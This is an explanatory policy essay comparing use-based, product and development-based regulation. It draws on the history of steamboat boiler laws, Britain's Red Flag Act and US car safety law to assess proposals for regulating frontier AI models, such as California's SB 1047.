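# Regulating the use or the development of a technology: lessons for AI from steam, cars, aviation and nuclear power

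## What is the difference between regulating a technology's use and regulating its development?

A common claim in artificial intelligence (AI) policy is that governments have regulated how people use a technology but not how its makers build it. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault (2025) concluded that lawmakers should treat AI the same way.

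The history relevant to this claim is mostly about safety law. Accidents with steam engines, cars, aircraft and nuclear power stations have killed people, and governments responded with speed limits, pilots' licences, standards that a car must meet before anyone can sell it, and permits that a company needs before it starts building a reactor. Whether the claim holds depends on how one classifies rules like these. The usual division into "use" and "development" works badly because "development" covers both permits to build and standards for the finished product, which constrain the maker at different times and in different ways.

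Harm can also come about in several ways, as a kitchen chair shows. Its design intent, meaning what the maker built it to do, is to hold up a seated person. Sitting on it at dinner is the intended use. Standing on it to change a light bulb is foreseeable misuse, because the maker did not intend it but could reasonably have expected it. Swinging it at somebody in a fight is deliberate misuse, because the user means to do harm. If a glued joint gives way under someone sitting on the chair, that is an accident without misuse.

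The maker intended no injury in any of these cases. A stronger joint would have prevented the accident and might have helped the person changing the bulb, but it would not have protected the victim of the fight, who has to rely on the law of assault. So a harmless purpose does not by itself settle whether a legislator should write a rule for the user or for the maker, and courts have had to decide case by case how far a maker is responsible for misuse. Weapons are a separate case because their makers build them to harm, so strict control of their manufacture is weak evidence about how to regulate technologies with peaceful purposes.

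### Stages and kinds of rule

A government can regulate a technology at any stage of its life. People experiment, settle on a design and manufacture it. A firm then sells it, an organisation or household operates it, and individuals behave well or badly while using it. Real projects return to earlier stages, such as when engineers revise a design after a failed test, but this order is good enough for sorting laws.

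Three kinds of rule can apply to a technology. A use-based rule, such as a speed limit, governs how people or firms operate the technology once it is available. A product rule, such as a crash-test standard, sets a condition that a design or finished product must meet before anyone may sell it or put it into service. A development-based rule governs research, testing or building before release. One of the clearest examples is the requirement for a permit to build a reactor.

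| Stage | A real rule | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | A US drug company must file an application with the Food and Drug Administration before it first tests a new drug on people. | Development-based |
| Design | An aircraft maker needs a type certificate, the aviation regulator's approval of the design. | Product |
| Manufacture | A 1996 US rule requires meat and poultry plants to find the points in their process where they can control contamination, and to control it there. | Development-based |
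| Sale | A carmaker must certify that a new car meets US federal safety standards before selling it. | Product |
| Operation | A 1992 US rule requires sites that use large amounts of dangerous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong and guard against it. | Use-based |
| Individual conduct | A driver must keep to the speed limit. | Use-based |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The 1992 chemical rule regulates use if the technology is the chemical plant, which the company operates. If the technology is the chemicals that leave the plant, the same rule regulates how the company makes them. Product rules also affect design long before a sale, because an engineer who knows that the finished car must pass a crash test will design for it from the start. In practice, a crash-test standard still allows a company to build and wreck as many bad prototypes as it likes if it doesn't sell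 them, while a reactor company needs a construction permit before it can start building.

In AI policy, "development" usually covers both product rules and development-based rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe the debate as a choice between regulating AI models and regulating their uses. They report that supporters of use-based rules want to spare model developers both licensing regimes and technical standards. But a licence to train a model would be a development-based rule, because a company could not start training without one. A technical standard that a model had to meet at release would be a product rule, and it would not restrict the developer's experiments.

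This looseness could have legal consequences. The White House's policy framework of March 2026 recommends that Congress stop US states from regulating "AI development", according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Suppose Congress did so, and a state wanted to forbid the sale of any model that an outside tester could get to explain how to make nerve gas. If "development" covers everything that affects what the finished model is like, the state could not pass that law. If it covers only research, training and testing, the state could argue that its law is allowed because it sets a condition of sale. The European Union's AI Act is more precise. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model, which Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* reproduces, excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping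 before it places them on the market.

How easily a critic can refute the historical claim depends on what "development" means. If regulating development includes setting rules for products, a law requiring seat belts is a counterexample, and there are many others. If it includes only rules on research, testing and building, the claim is harder to refute, because a critic would have to find governments that intervened before there was a product to sell.

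A law's trigger, the fact that brings a company or a model under it, can also be confused with the kind of rule the law contains. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered AI models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and a later amendment added a minimum training cost of 100 million dollars. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather cover companies, for instance those that spend more than 1 billion dollars a year on advanced AI research and development. This choice affects whom a law reaches but not what kind of rule it contains. A duty to guard secret algorithms against theft, or to vet new staff, is development-based whichever trigger the law uses, because it governs how a developer works.

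### Rules in advance and liability afterwards

All the rules in the table apply whether or not anyone has been harmed. Governments also use liability, a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. Perault relies heavily on liability, since in his examples people answer for what they did with a computer or hammer after they have done it. But the choice between advance rules and liability is separate from the choice between regulating use and regulating development. A speed limit and a reactor permit are both advance rules, and liability can fall on a careless driver or on the company that built the car.

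The Harvard economist Steven Shavell worked out much of the theory of when each tool does better. In the ideal case, liability works without a regulator. A firm that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it would avert. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) shows that this holds under both basic liability rules. Under strict liability the injurer always pays, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the court's standard requires. If the court sets that standard correctly, meeting it is the firm's cheapest option.

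Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four factors that determine whether liability or regulation better suits an activity.

One factor is who knows more about the risk. A company usually knows its own process better than an official does, which favours liability, because liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company. A regulator who cannot tell firms apart has to set one standard for all of them. Shavell (1983) showed in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that the best uniform standard fits a firm of average risk, so safer firms spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. But a government agency may hold evidence about a hazard that no single firm has collected, and firms that underestimate a danger will take too little care even if they expect to pay for every injury.

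A second factor is whether the injurer can pay for the harm. Shavell notes that even large firms can often cause harm far exceeding their assets. A third is whether the injurer can avoid being sued, either because victims cannot trace the harm to its source or because it is spread so thinly that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. Pollution is the usual example.

The remaining factor is administrative cost. Liability has some advantage here, because courts spend money only when harm occurs, while inspectors must be paid even when it doesn't. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

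A firm's limited ability to pay can greatly weaken the deterrent effect of liability. For example, a firm with $10 million in assets might run a process that has a 1% chance of causing $100 million in harm. A $500,000 precaution would remove the risk. The expected harm is $1 million (1% of $100 million), so the precaution would save society twice what it costs. But the firm cannot pay out more than it owns, so its expected payment is only $100,000 (1% of $10 million). If liability is the only threat, the firm will not spend $500,000 on the precaution to save itself $100,000.

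Shavell's 1983 model gives the general formula. Let *p* be the chance of an accident, *q* the chance that victims sue, *h* the harm and *y* the firm's assets. The expected harm to society is *p* × *h*, and the firm's expected payment is

*p* × *q* × min(*h*, *y*),

where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. The firm in the example would need assets of 50 million dollars before the threat of liability matched the cost of the precaution, and that is on the assumption that victims always sue. If they sue only half the time, it would need the full 100 million. A court can correct for the chance of escape by raising damages (if victims sue half the time, double damages restore the incentive). It has no such remedy against a firm without money, since a larger bill that the firm cannot pay changes nothing.

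A rule set in advance could require the precaution, and in this case it would be right to. But under the same rule, a neighbouring firm whose chance of disaster is one in a thousand would waste money by spending 500,000 dollars to avert 100,000 dollars of expected harm. An official who cannot tell the two firms apart will cause such waste fairly often.

Because regulation and liability fail in different ways, in Shavell's model it is generally better to use both. Regulation sets a minimum standard, and liability pushes the riskier firms to exceed it, so the regulator can set the standard lower than it would without liability. One tool is enough only in extreme cases. Liability is enough when firms can always pay and victims always sue. Regulation is enough when firms can pay very little or are hardly ever sued, because liability then adds nothing to a well-chosen rule. In 1984 Shavell made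 the broad judgement, based on theory rather than measurement, that existing law roughly followed this pattern, with liability covering ordinary accidents and direct regulation covering serious hazards to health and the environment.

Innovation complicates the comparison in two ways. First, courts that apply a negligence standard look at how much care a firm took, and Shavell counts research and development among the choices that are hard to include in such a standard. A firm can therefore meet the standard and still do too little research into safer designs. Second, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that liability can discourage new ventures, which is a common complaint about advance rules. Because courts make errors, a firm cannot predict what a lawsuit will cost it, and this uncertainty keeps some firms from entering a market or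 trying something new. A safety standard that the government sets in advance can then encourage activity, if meeting it protects a firm from some or all later liability.

### Design, performance and management standards

Rules set in advance also differ in what they require a firm to do. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish three types. A design standard, which they call technology-based, prescribes particular equipment or steps, and might require an electric heater to have a switch that cuts the power when it tips over. A performance standard prescribes a result and leaves the method to the firm. It might require that the heater not set fire to a cloth in a specified test. A management standard requires the firm to make its own plan for finding and controlling hazards. The manufacturer might have to study how its heaters could start fires, write procedures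 to prevent that and check that the procedures work.

The 1996 meat-plant rule is a management standard that came out of a failure of inspection. US government inspectors had long examined carcasses by sight and smell, a method nicknamed "poke and sniff" that is poor at detecting microbes. The rule requires each plant to analyse the hazards at every step of processing, pick the points where it can control them, set a limit for each point, monitor the limits and keep records. The government can review the plan and the records and take its own samples, but a plant can start without having its plan approved. The 1992 chemical rule works in much the same way. US regulators began looking for a new approach to chemical accidents after the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people.

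Coglianese and Lazer find that management standards can work well where firms differ greatly and the regulator has trouble measuring the outcome it cares about. But these standards are vague, because nobody can say exactly what good management consists of, and the regulator has to get involved in several stages of a firm's work to judge how well it is managed.

Measurement is also a problem for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that experts disagree about which of a model's properties should cause concern and how to measure the dangerous ones. SB 1047 therefore relied on a management standard. Developers would have had to submit safety plans explaining how they would test for and reduce the risk of "critical harms", which the bill defined as certain outcomes with mass casualties or more than 500 million dollars in damage.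 California's attorney general could also have sought damages from a developer that failed to take reasonable care and caused such a harm. This combination of a development-based rule and liability resembled the joint approach in Shavell's model, although a harm on that scale could exceed what some developers can pay.

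## What did the first safety laws for steam engines control?

The first federal safety laws in the United States dealt with steamboats, because their boilers often exploded. A boiler was a closed iron cylinder in which a fire turned water into steam. It could burst if the pressure became too high for the metal, or if the water ran low and the fire weakened the exposed metal. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that most explosions happened at or near docks. On early boats the main drive shaft powered the water pumps, so the pumps stopped when the boat did, but the crew kept the fire burning so they could leave sooner. A separately powered pump or a more careful crew could have prevented many of these accidents. Lawmakers therefore had reason to regulate both the boat and how crews ran it.

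Some states acted before the federal government did. Alabama required inspections in 1826 and other states followed, but Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* notes that these laws covered only travel within each state. *Administration and "The Democracy"* (Mashaw, 2008) cites a case in which a federal court refused to apply Louisiana's rules to a boat whose route from New Orleans to Pittsburgh crossed the waters of ten states.

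The federal government began by paying for research. After an explosion near Memphis killed about 60 people in 1830, it funded experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts. Researchers there blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that water in a hot boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. But few people on the rivers heard about the results.

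### The Act of 1838

On April 25, 1838, all four boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded moments after it left its dock in Cincinnati. About 150 of its 260 to 280 passengers died or went missing, according to Lindsey's *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026). The Senate had already passed a safety bill that year, and the disaster prompted the House to act.

In July 1838, the U.S. Congress passed an Act that barred steamboats from carrying goods or passengers without a new licence. To get one, the owner needed a certificate that the hull and boilers were sound. This product rule was vague because the Act did not define "sound" or tell inspectors how to check. The Act also required lifeboats, fire-fighting equipment, and iron rods or chains in place of the hemp ropes that connected the wheel to the rudder. Congress dropped the steering requirement in 1843 because it made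 boats hard to manoeuvre. The Act's rules on use were to employ experienced engineers and to open the safety valve, which lets steam escape, whenever the boat stopped.

The Act otherwise relied on liability and criminal law. In a lawsuit, an explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could rebut it. Captains, engineers and pilots whose negligence killed someone could be tried for manslaughter.

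These deterrents failed, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing, as Shavell's theory would predict. Juries were also unwilling to convict. Mashaw cites an 1848 report by the Commissioner of Patents, who found only 18 federal prosecutions in the Act's first decade. Nine ended in convictions, and six of those defendants later escaped some or all of their penalty.

Inspection was little more effective. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, often without knowing the applicants or the trade, and the owner paid the inspector five dollars for each certificate. Since boats travelled long distances, an owner could look for a lenient inspector. The rule about safety valves may even have been dangerous, because the Commissioner found that opening a valve by hand could sometimes cause an explosion.

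### The Act of 1852

The *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson River on July 28, 1852, after racing a rival boat. It had about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least 70 people died. Congress passed a second Steamboat Act 33 days later. Lindsey presents the Act as hasty lawmaking, but a Senate committee had recommended many of its technical provisions in 1840. Boiler explosions had also killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the Act, according to Encyclopedia.com's entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*. The fire helps to explain the Act's timing much more than its contents.

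The new product rules were far more exact. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its permitted working pressure. (Water hardly compresses, so a boiler that fails this test leaks or splits instead of exploding.) The reference case was a new high-pressure boiler 42 inches across, made of good iron plates a quarter of an inch thick. It could work at 110 pounds per square inch if it passed a test at 165. Inspectors rated other boilers by comparing their strength with this one. The stress in the wall of a cylinder is proportional to

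pressure × diameter ÷ wall thickness,

so a boiler twice as wide, made of the same plates, could safely carry only half the pressure. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, the Act combined a performance standard (the water test) with a design standard (the plates).

The law that the U.S. Congress enacted also applied to manufacturers. Makers had to stamp their name and the quality of the iron on every boiler plate, and anyone who built a boiler for a passenger steamer from unstamped iron owed a $500 penalty. This comes close to a development-based rule, since a builder could break the law before anyone used the boiler, but its purpose was to control a property of the finished product. The Act did not require permission to design or experiment with a new engine.

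The Act's text contradicts Lindsey's claim that it let licensed pilots and engineers run their boats almost as they liked, apart from limits on boiler pressure and a ban on tampering with safety equipment. The Act also restricted cargoes such as gunpowder and turpentine, made it an offence to let the water in a boiler fall too low, and required the new supervising inspectors to write rules for boats passing each other. On some long voyages it limited the number of passengers, with a penalty of the fare plus ten dollars for each extra person.

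One provision combined a rule on use with strict liability. If a river pilot thought fog or darkness made it unsafe to continue, the crew had to anchor or moor the boat. The captain could overrule the pilot, but then he and the owners had to pay for any resulting injury to passengers, even if they had been careful.

### Deaths before and after 1852

Lindsey says that accidents continued after 1852 but cites a book published in 1846, so evidence of the Act's effects has to come from elsewhere. The government compared 1,571 deaths in the five years before the Act with 315 on the western rivers in the five years after. Mashaw warns that the earlier figure came from newspapers, which probably exaggerated. In the late 1850s, newspapers reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. Halving the earlier figure would still leave about 785 deaths, more than twice the later total.

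A better measure is the number of deaths per mile travelled. The historian John Burke's 1966 article "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" described how federal laws gradually brought a failing, unregulated industry under control. Langlois and colleagues tested this account with estimates of the miles that passengers and crew travelled on the western rivers. In their data, boiler explosions killed an average of about 105 people per billion miles in the five years up to 1852, and about 19 in the next five. The rate then rose to about 42 in 1858–60, still well below the rate before 1853.

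But steamboats were already becoming safer before the 1852 Act. Explosions per mile fell by two-thirds between 1838 and 1852, as boats gained separately powered pumps and better gauges. Langlois and colleagues allowed for this trend, the age of the fleet and crowding on board, and estimated that the rate of explosions after 1852 was about 65% lower than it would otherwise have been, and the death rate about 83% lower. They found no measurable effect of the 1838 Act.

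A projection of the earlier trend suggests that, without the change in 1852, explosions would have been more than four times as frequent in 1853 but only about 1.7 times as frequent in 1860. On this estimate, the Act mainly brought forward improvements that would have come anyway, though without it many people would have died in the meantime.

The study is a first draft based on only 36 years of data, and its figures leave out fires like the one on the *Henry Clay*. Its method also cannot fully separate the Act's effect from that of other changes at about the same time, such as the spread of the new pumps. The researchers still found a drop, though a less clear one, when they moved the supposed date of the change to 1854 or 1856, but found none when they moved it to 1848 or 1850. The Act therefore probably saved lives, but its exact contribution is uncertain. Langlois and colleagues give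 most of the credit to the water-pressure test, a product rule, and suggest that government-funded research may have mattered even more than regulation.

### The Act of 1871

On April 27, 1865, a boiler explosion destroyed the *Sultana* on the Mississippi near Memphis, killing an estimated 1,700 or more people. The boat was certified for 376 passengers but was carrying over 2,400, most of them Union soldiers going home from Confederate prison camps. A boilermaker had at first insisted on a more thorough repair of one of its boilers, but then agreed to patch it. Stricter rules alone would have done little good, because the people in charge were already ignoring the existing ones.

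Congress passed a smaller safety law in 1866, and in 1871 it put the inspectors under a national Steamboat Inspection Service with a single head. Lindsey reads the 1871 Act as a shift in focus from how people made steamboats to how they used them, citing its limits on passenger numbers. The table sorts the main provisions of all three Acts.

| Act | Product rules | Use-based rules |
|---|---|---|
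| 1838 | Inspection of hulls and boilers, without defined standards; lifeboats and fire equipment | Experienced engineers; safety valve open when stopped |
| 1852 | Boiler materials and plate thickness; pressure tests; pumps, lifeboats and life preservers | Licences for pilots and engineers; limits on boiler pressure and cargo; passenger limits on some long voyages |
| 1871 | Updated boiler standards; regular inspection of hulls, machinery and lifesaving equipment | Licences extended to captains and chief mates; wider passenger limits |

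Some entries could go in either column. An annual inspection, for example, checks both how well the builder made the boat and how well the owner has maintained it.

Lindsey's reading doesn't fit this record well. Passenger limits already existed in 1852, and Lindsey reports that the 1871 Act updated the boiler standards. The federal code that followed, *Title 52 Steam Vessels*, has sections on boiler construction, plate thickness, steam pressure and officers' licences. The 1871 Act mainly changed enforcement. The record gives much better support to Lindsey's broader conclusion that a safety law should cover both how people build a technology and how they use it. Lindsey applies this conclusion to California's SB 1047, and also faults that bill for leaving technical details until later, as the 1838 Act did.

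### Boilers on land

Factories and railways used steam boilers too, but each explosion usually killed fewer people and caused less public alarm. State legislatures repeatedly rejected inspection laws for these boilers. According to an article reproduced by Maritime History of the Great Lakes, legislators did not want to burden the makers and buyers of portable boilers for farms and oil wells. The writer found reports of 1,985 explosions in country districts from 1886 to 1896, compared with 157 in cities and towns, although the cities used far more steam power.

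In March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and burned, and 58 people died. A 1907 state law created a Board of Boiler Rules to set standards for boiler design and construction. If every state had set its own standards, manufacturers would have had to build to a different one for each state. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers therefore wrote a common boiler code, whose first edition is dated 1914, and states made it law by adopting it.

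The boiler code consisted mainly of product rules. As early as 1832, a House committee had doubted that Congress knew enough to specify how to build a steamboat. The code dealt with this problem because engineers supplied the technical detail and legislatures made it binding.

### Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865

The Locomotive Act of 1865, better known as the Red Flag Act, is a standard example of overregulation. It covered self-propelled vehicles on British roads, which included steam traction engines weighing up to 14 tons. Each vehicle needed a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. The speed limit was 4 miles per hour on open roads and 2 in towns.

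Members of Parliament spoke of real dangers, such as fatal accidents, frightened horses and engines nine feet wide on roads twelve feet wide. Commercial interests also played a part. *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects* (Marsden, 2015) reports intense lobbying by the railways and the operators of horse-drawn carriages.

The Act mainly regulated use. It restricted how people could drive a vehicle on the road but did not require manufacturers to submit designs for approval. It could still discourage development because it treated a one-ton car the same as a 14-ton traction engine, so an inventor who built a lighter vehicle that was easier to stop could not legally drive it any faster.

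Parliament relaxed the rules in stages. An Act of 1878 cut the distance a person had to walk ahead of the vehicle to 20 yards and let local authorities decide whether to require a flag, according to Worcester People and Places' *Early Restrictions on Mechanical Vehicles* (2023). The Act set no minimum size for the flag, so the British agent for Benz engines gave his small son a pencil with an inch of red ribbon, which annoyed the police. In 1896 another Act freed light vehicles from the old restrictions and raised their speed limit to 14 miles per hour, which officials then cut to 12.

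Sources disagree about how far the 1865 Act held back British motoring. Marsden quotes a writer who said it "effectively stopped innovation in powered road transport in Britain" for more than 25 years. Lindsey concludes that the Act's costs far outweighed its benefits, but adds in a footnote that proving it caused Britain to lose its lead is beyond the article's scope. Worcester People and Places' *The Horseless Carriage* (2023) also blames restrictive laws, but adds that Britain's successful railways and cheap coal reduced interest in the internal combustion engine.

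Benz and Daimler introduced their engines to the public between 1882 and 1886, so the Act can't have delayed petrol cars in Britain by much more than a decade before the 1896 reform. It may have done more damage to steam carriages, which British engineers had been developing since the 1830s. The Act very likely had some effect, since few people would buy a car they could drive only at walking pace. But these accounts don't separate the effect of the law from that of the railways and cheap coal.

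The British Act contained few rules about the vehicle itself, but it took away most of a car's advantage over a horse. American steamboat owners faced far more detailed rules about the boats themselves, but the boats remained useful. Under the 1852 Act, owners paid at most 35 dollars a year for inspection, plus the cost of the required equipment. Passenger travel on the western rivers grew by 37% between 1852 and 1860, which was slower than before, but railways were taking some of the traffic.

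## Why did car safety law turn from the driver to the vehicle?

For about sixty years, American states tried to make driving safer mainly by regulating drivers and improving roads. In 1901, Connecticut limited cars to 12 miles per hour in cities and 15 in rural areas. Missouri began requiring driving licences in 1903 but did not require a driving test until 1952. States and cities added traffic police, driver education and campaigns for careful driving. Some states also required working brakes and lamps, but before the 1960s few rules dealt with how well a car protected people in a crash.

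The focus on drivers suited the carmakers. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021), a history written for the Federal Highway Administration, describes an industry that supported better roads and more skilful drivers while it made cars bigger, more powerful and faster. Safety campaigners often blamed crashes on the driver, "the nut behind the wheel". Carmakers also had a commercial reason to avoid talking about safety. In 1956 Ford advertised a car with many safety features under the slogan "Lifeguard Design", and when it sold badly the industry stopped using safety to sell cars.

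Two magazine articles challenged this view in April 1959. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a political scientist and later a US senator, argued in "Epidemic on the Highways" that engineers already knew how to make cars safer. Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, made a similar case in "The Safe Car You Can't Buy". Moynihan became an assistant secretary of labor and in 1964 hired Nader as a part-time consultant.

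### Haddon's matrix

Moynihan's word "epidemic" fitted the work of William Haddon, a physician trained in public health. Doctors fighting malaria drain swamps, put up nets and treat the sick, as well as telling people to avoid mosquitoes, and Haddon thought about injuries in the same way. Crash injuries are directly caused by energy reaching the body faster than it can withstand, and there are many points at which someone could reduce that energy or slow it down.

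Simple mechanics shows how much the car's design matters. A person who stops from speed *v* over a distance *d* undergoes an average deceleration of

*v*² ÷ 2*d*.

In a crash at 30 miles per hour, a person stopped within 5 centimetres by a rigid dashboard decelerates at about 180 times the acceleration of gravity. If a crumpling front end and a seat belt stretch the stop to 60 centimetres, the deceleration falls to about 15 times gravity, even though the driver made the same mistake.

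Haddon later arranged the possible measures in a grid, now known as the Haddon matrix. Suppose a tired driver on a two-lane road at night drifts over the centre line and hits an oncoming car head-on. The grid might look like this:

| | Person | Vehicle | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | The driver stops to rest | Good headlights and brakes; a warning when the car leaves its lane | A barrier or rumble strip along the centre line |
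| During the crash | Everyone wears a seat belt | A front end that crumples, a steering column that collapses, air bags | No trees or poles beside the road for a spinning car to hit |
| After the crash | A passenger knows first aid | A fuel tank that doesn't leak; doors that still open | A fast ambulance and a hospital with a trauma unit |

Before the 1960s, policy concentrated on the "person" and "surroundings" boxes in the top row. Many measures in the "person" column need use-based rules, and many in the "vehicle" column need product rules. The "surroundings" column consists mostly of public works and medical services. No measure in any of the nine boxes needs a rule on research.

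Ralph Nader told a Senate subcommittee in February 1966 that people will make mistakes, look out of the window or drive drunk, so they and anyone they hit need a "second line of defense", a car that protects people when it crashes. He wanted to give this priority because the car was the factor society could control most. He also cited work at the federal Bureau of Public Roads, which had found that most accidents involved normally responsible drivers working near the limits of their ability.

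The cause of a crash can differ from the cause of an injury. The driver in the example caused the collision by falling asleep, but a rigid steering column could still have killed him. A survey that the federal car safety regulator published in 2008 seems to support the older view, since it attributed about 95% of accidents to driver error or road conditions and only 2.4% to the condition of the vehicle, but those figures cover the causes of crashes, not of injuries. Nader's argument requires only that cars be easier to change than drivers, even if drivers are at fault. Two years after Nader's testimony, a federal appeals court used similar reasoning about a carmaker's liability in *Larsen v. General Motors*.

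### The two Acts of 1966

Steamboat laws followed disasters that killed dozens or hundreds of people at once, but no single accident set off the federal car safety laws. Cars killed people one or two at a time, and by 1966 they were killing about 50,000 Americans a year. Senator Abraham Ribicoff opened hearings on the federal role in traffic safety in March 1965. That November, Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which attacked the whole safety establishment and singled out the Chevrolet Corvair, a General Motors car that he considered prone to skid and roll over.

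Shortly before the book came out, General Motors (GM) hired a lawyer, who chose a private detective agency to look for material to discredit Nader. Investigators asked his friends and relatives why he was unmarried and whether he was antisemitic. When two men followed Nader into a Senate building, the subcommittee's chief counsel told Ribicoff, "I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed." GM admitted the investigation on March 9, 1966, and its president apologised before the subcommittee on March 22, at a hearing shown live on national television. The company later paid Nader $425,000 to settle his lawsuit.

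The scandal probably did more to strengthen the legislation than to start it. President Lyndon Johnson sent Congress his proposals on March 2, a week before GM's admission, and both Senate committees then made them stricter. The Senate passed the vehicle bill 76 to 0, and the House approved the final vehicle bill 365 to 0 and the final highway safety bill 360 to 3. Johnson signed both on September 9, 1966, and put Haddon in charge of carrying them out.

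The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act gave the federal government power to set safety standards for all new vehicles. The Highway Safety Act set up a national framework for state programmes on roads and drivers, with federal money to support them. Congress therefore added rules for cars as products without really turning away from the driver. It also wanted the states to improve their rules on how cars were used, and the states continued to license drivers.

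### How a vehicle standard works

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), as it has been called since the end of 1970, enforces the vehicle Act. The Act requires its standards to be practicable, meet a need for safety and be objective, so in practice they set tests with measurable results. In one frontal crash test, a car carrying belted dummies hits a rigid barrier at up to 35 miles per hour. Instruments in the dummies record the forces on the head, chest and legs, and each reading must stay below a limit. The chest of an average-sized male dummy, for example, may not decelerate at more than 60 times the acceleration of gravity, except for very brief peaks. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, this is a performance standard, because the maker can pass with any combination of belts, air bags and bodywork.

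The maker then certifies its own cars. It decides what tests and calculations it needs, and attaches a label to each car declaring that it meets every applicable standard. NHTSA does not approve the design and normally tests nothing before the car goes on sale. Afterwards it buys some cars and has laboratories test them. If a model fails, the maker has to recall it, notify the owners and repair the cars.

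A car can meet every standard and still have a safety defect, such as a wheel that cracks. NHTSA learns of defects from owners' complaints, manufacturers' reports and its own investigations, and can order recalls for them. In the 1970s federal courts made it fairly easy for the government to win recall cases. It had to show that more than a trivial number of safety-related parts had failed, but not why they had failed or that anyone had been hurt. Failures that owners caused by overloading their cars could count if that misuse was reasonably foreseeable. Tesla's 2023 recall of about two million cars also concerned how people used the product. It added safeguards against drivers paying too little attention while using the Autopilot system.

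European countries use type approval, a form of pre-market approval. A national authority has a representative vehicle tested and checks that the maker can build every later car to match it. Once the authority approves the type, the maker can sell it throughout the European Union. The maker has to wait for approval, but the authority catches any misreading of the rules before the car reaches the road, while American regulators catch it afterwards. An authority can still miss what its test doesn't measure. European authorities approved millions of Volkswagen diesels with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

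Neither system requires a carmaker to get a licence for research or for testing prototypes on its own land.

### From new standards to recalls

In 1966, Congress expected to make cars safer mainly through standards. These were meant to be "technology-forcing", which meant making carmakers develop safety equipment they would not otherwise have pursued. Congress gave little thought to recalls. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (Mashaw and Harfst, 2017) describes how these priorities were reversed.

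Carmakers could challenge a standard in court before anyone had tried to comply with it, and NHTSA lost six of the ten such cases decided between 1968 and 1978. Judges asked for real-world evidence that a technology was practicable, which the agency could hardly supply for equipment that few cars had yet. In 1972 a court struck down most of a rule on passive restraints because it found the rule's test not objective enough. Passive restraints are devices, such as air bags, that protect people without any action on their part.

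The ruling left one option, an interlock that stopped a car from starting until the people in front buckled their seat belts. Ford had championed this device and NHTSA had opposed it. Carmakers fitted it to 1974 models, and angry drivers complained to Congress, which banned any standard requiring interlocks, or warning buzzers that sounded for more than eight seconds. The same law also strengthened recalls by making manufacturers repair defects free of charge. From 1984, states began to regulate use, fining people who did not wear seat belts.

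NHTSA came to rely more on recalls and less on new standards. The number of vehicles recalled rose from about 15 million in 1966–70 to over 39 million in 1976–80, while the agency reported that no major new standard for passenger cars took effect between 1974 and 1986. If only 2.4% of accidents come from the condition of the vehicle, recalls are a weak substitute for standards, because they only fix defects and some of those accidents come from worn tyres or poor maintenance. Mashaw and Harfst see no solid evidence that mass recalls are worth their cost, although they cite an estimate by Bae and Benitez Silva that recalling a model cuts its accidents by about 10%.

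After 2000, NHTSA began issuing major new standards again, but they mostly required equipment that carmakers were already fitting, had promised to fit or could fit easily. This was true of all eight major rules it issued between 2003 and 2013, seven of them on direct orders from Congress. The clearest example is electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. When NHTSA wrote its 2007 rule, 29% of new light vehicles had the system, makers planned to reach 71% by 2011, and 98% of existing systems met the new standard. The agency finished the rule in seven months and required the system on nearly all light vehicles from the 2012 model year. Mashaw and Harfst project from the earlier trend that carmakers would have reached that level without the rule between 2012 and 2015.

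Their explanation is American legal culture, meaning the combined attitude of courts, Congress and presidents, who distrust rules that coerce firms in advance but accept compensation or punishment after something has gone wrong. Recalls fit this attitude because, like liability, they follow a failure. Companies also have little reason to sue over a rule that copies industry practice, because they already meet it.

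Cary Coglianese disputes part of this history. He told a congressional subcommittee in 2013 that NHTSA had kept issuing a substantial body of rules after its defeats in court, and that those defeats had not led to more recalls. His count still shows a fall, from an average of 49 final rule documents a year in 1967–76 to 19 a year in the following decade. Mashaw and Harfst reply that counting rules reveals little about how much each one requires.

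There is strong evidence for a retreat but weaker evidence for its cause. Mashaw and Harfst themselves attribute the quiet years from 1987 to 2002 to several factors, including the Reagan administration's promise of relief for carmakers and a powerful House committee chairman who blocked new legislation. The early period was also less radical than the phrase "technology-forcing" suggests. NHTSA linked 18 life-saving technologies to its passenger-car standards. Carmakers had voluntarily introduced all 18 before the relevant standard, and 14 were already in at least half of new cars when the standard took effect.

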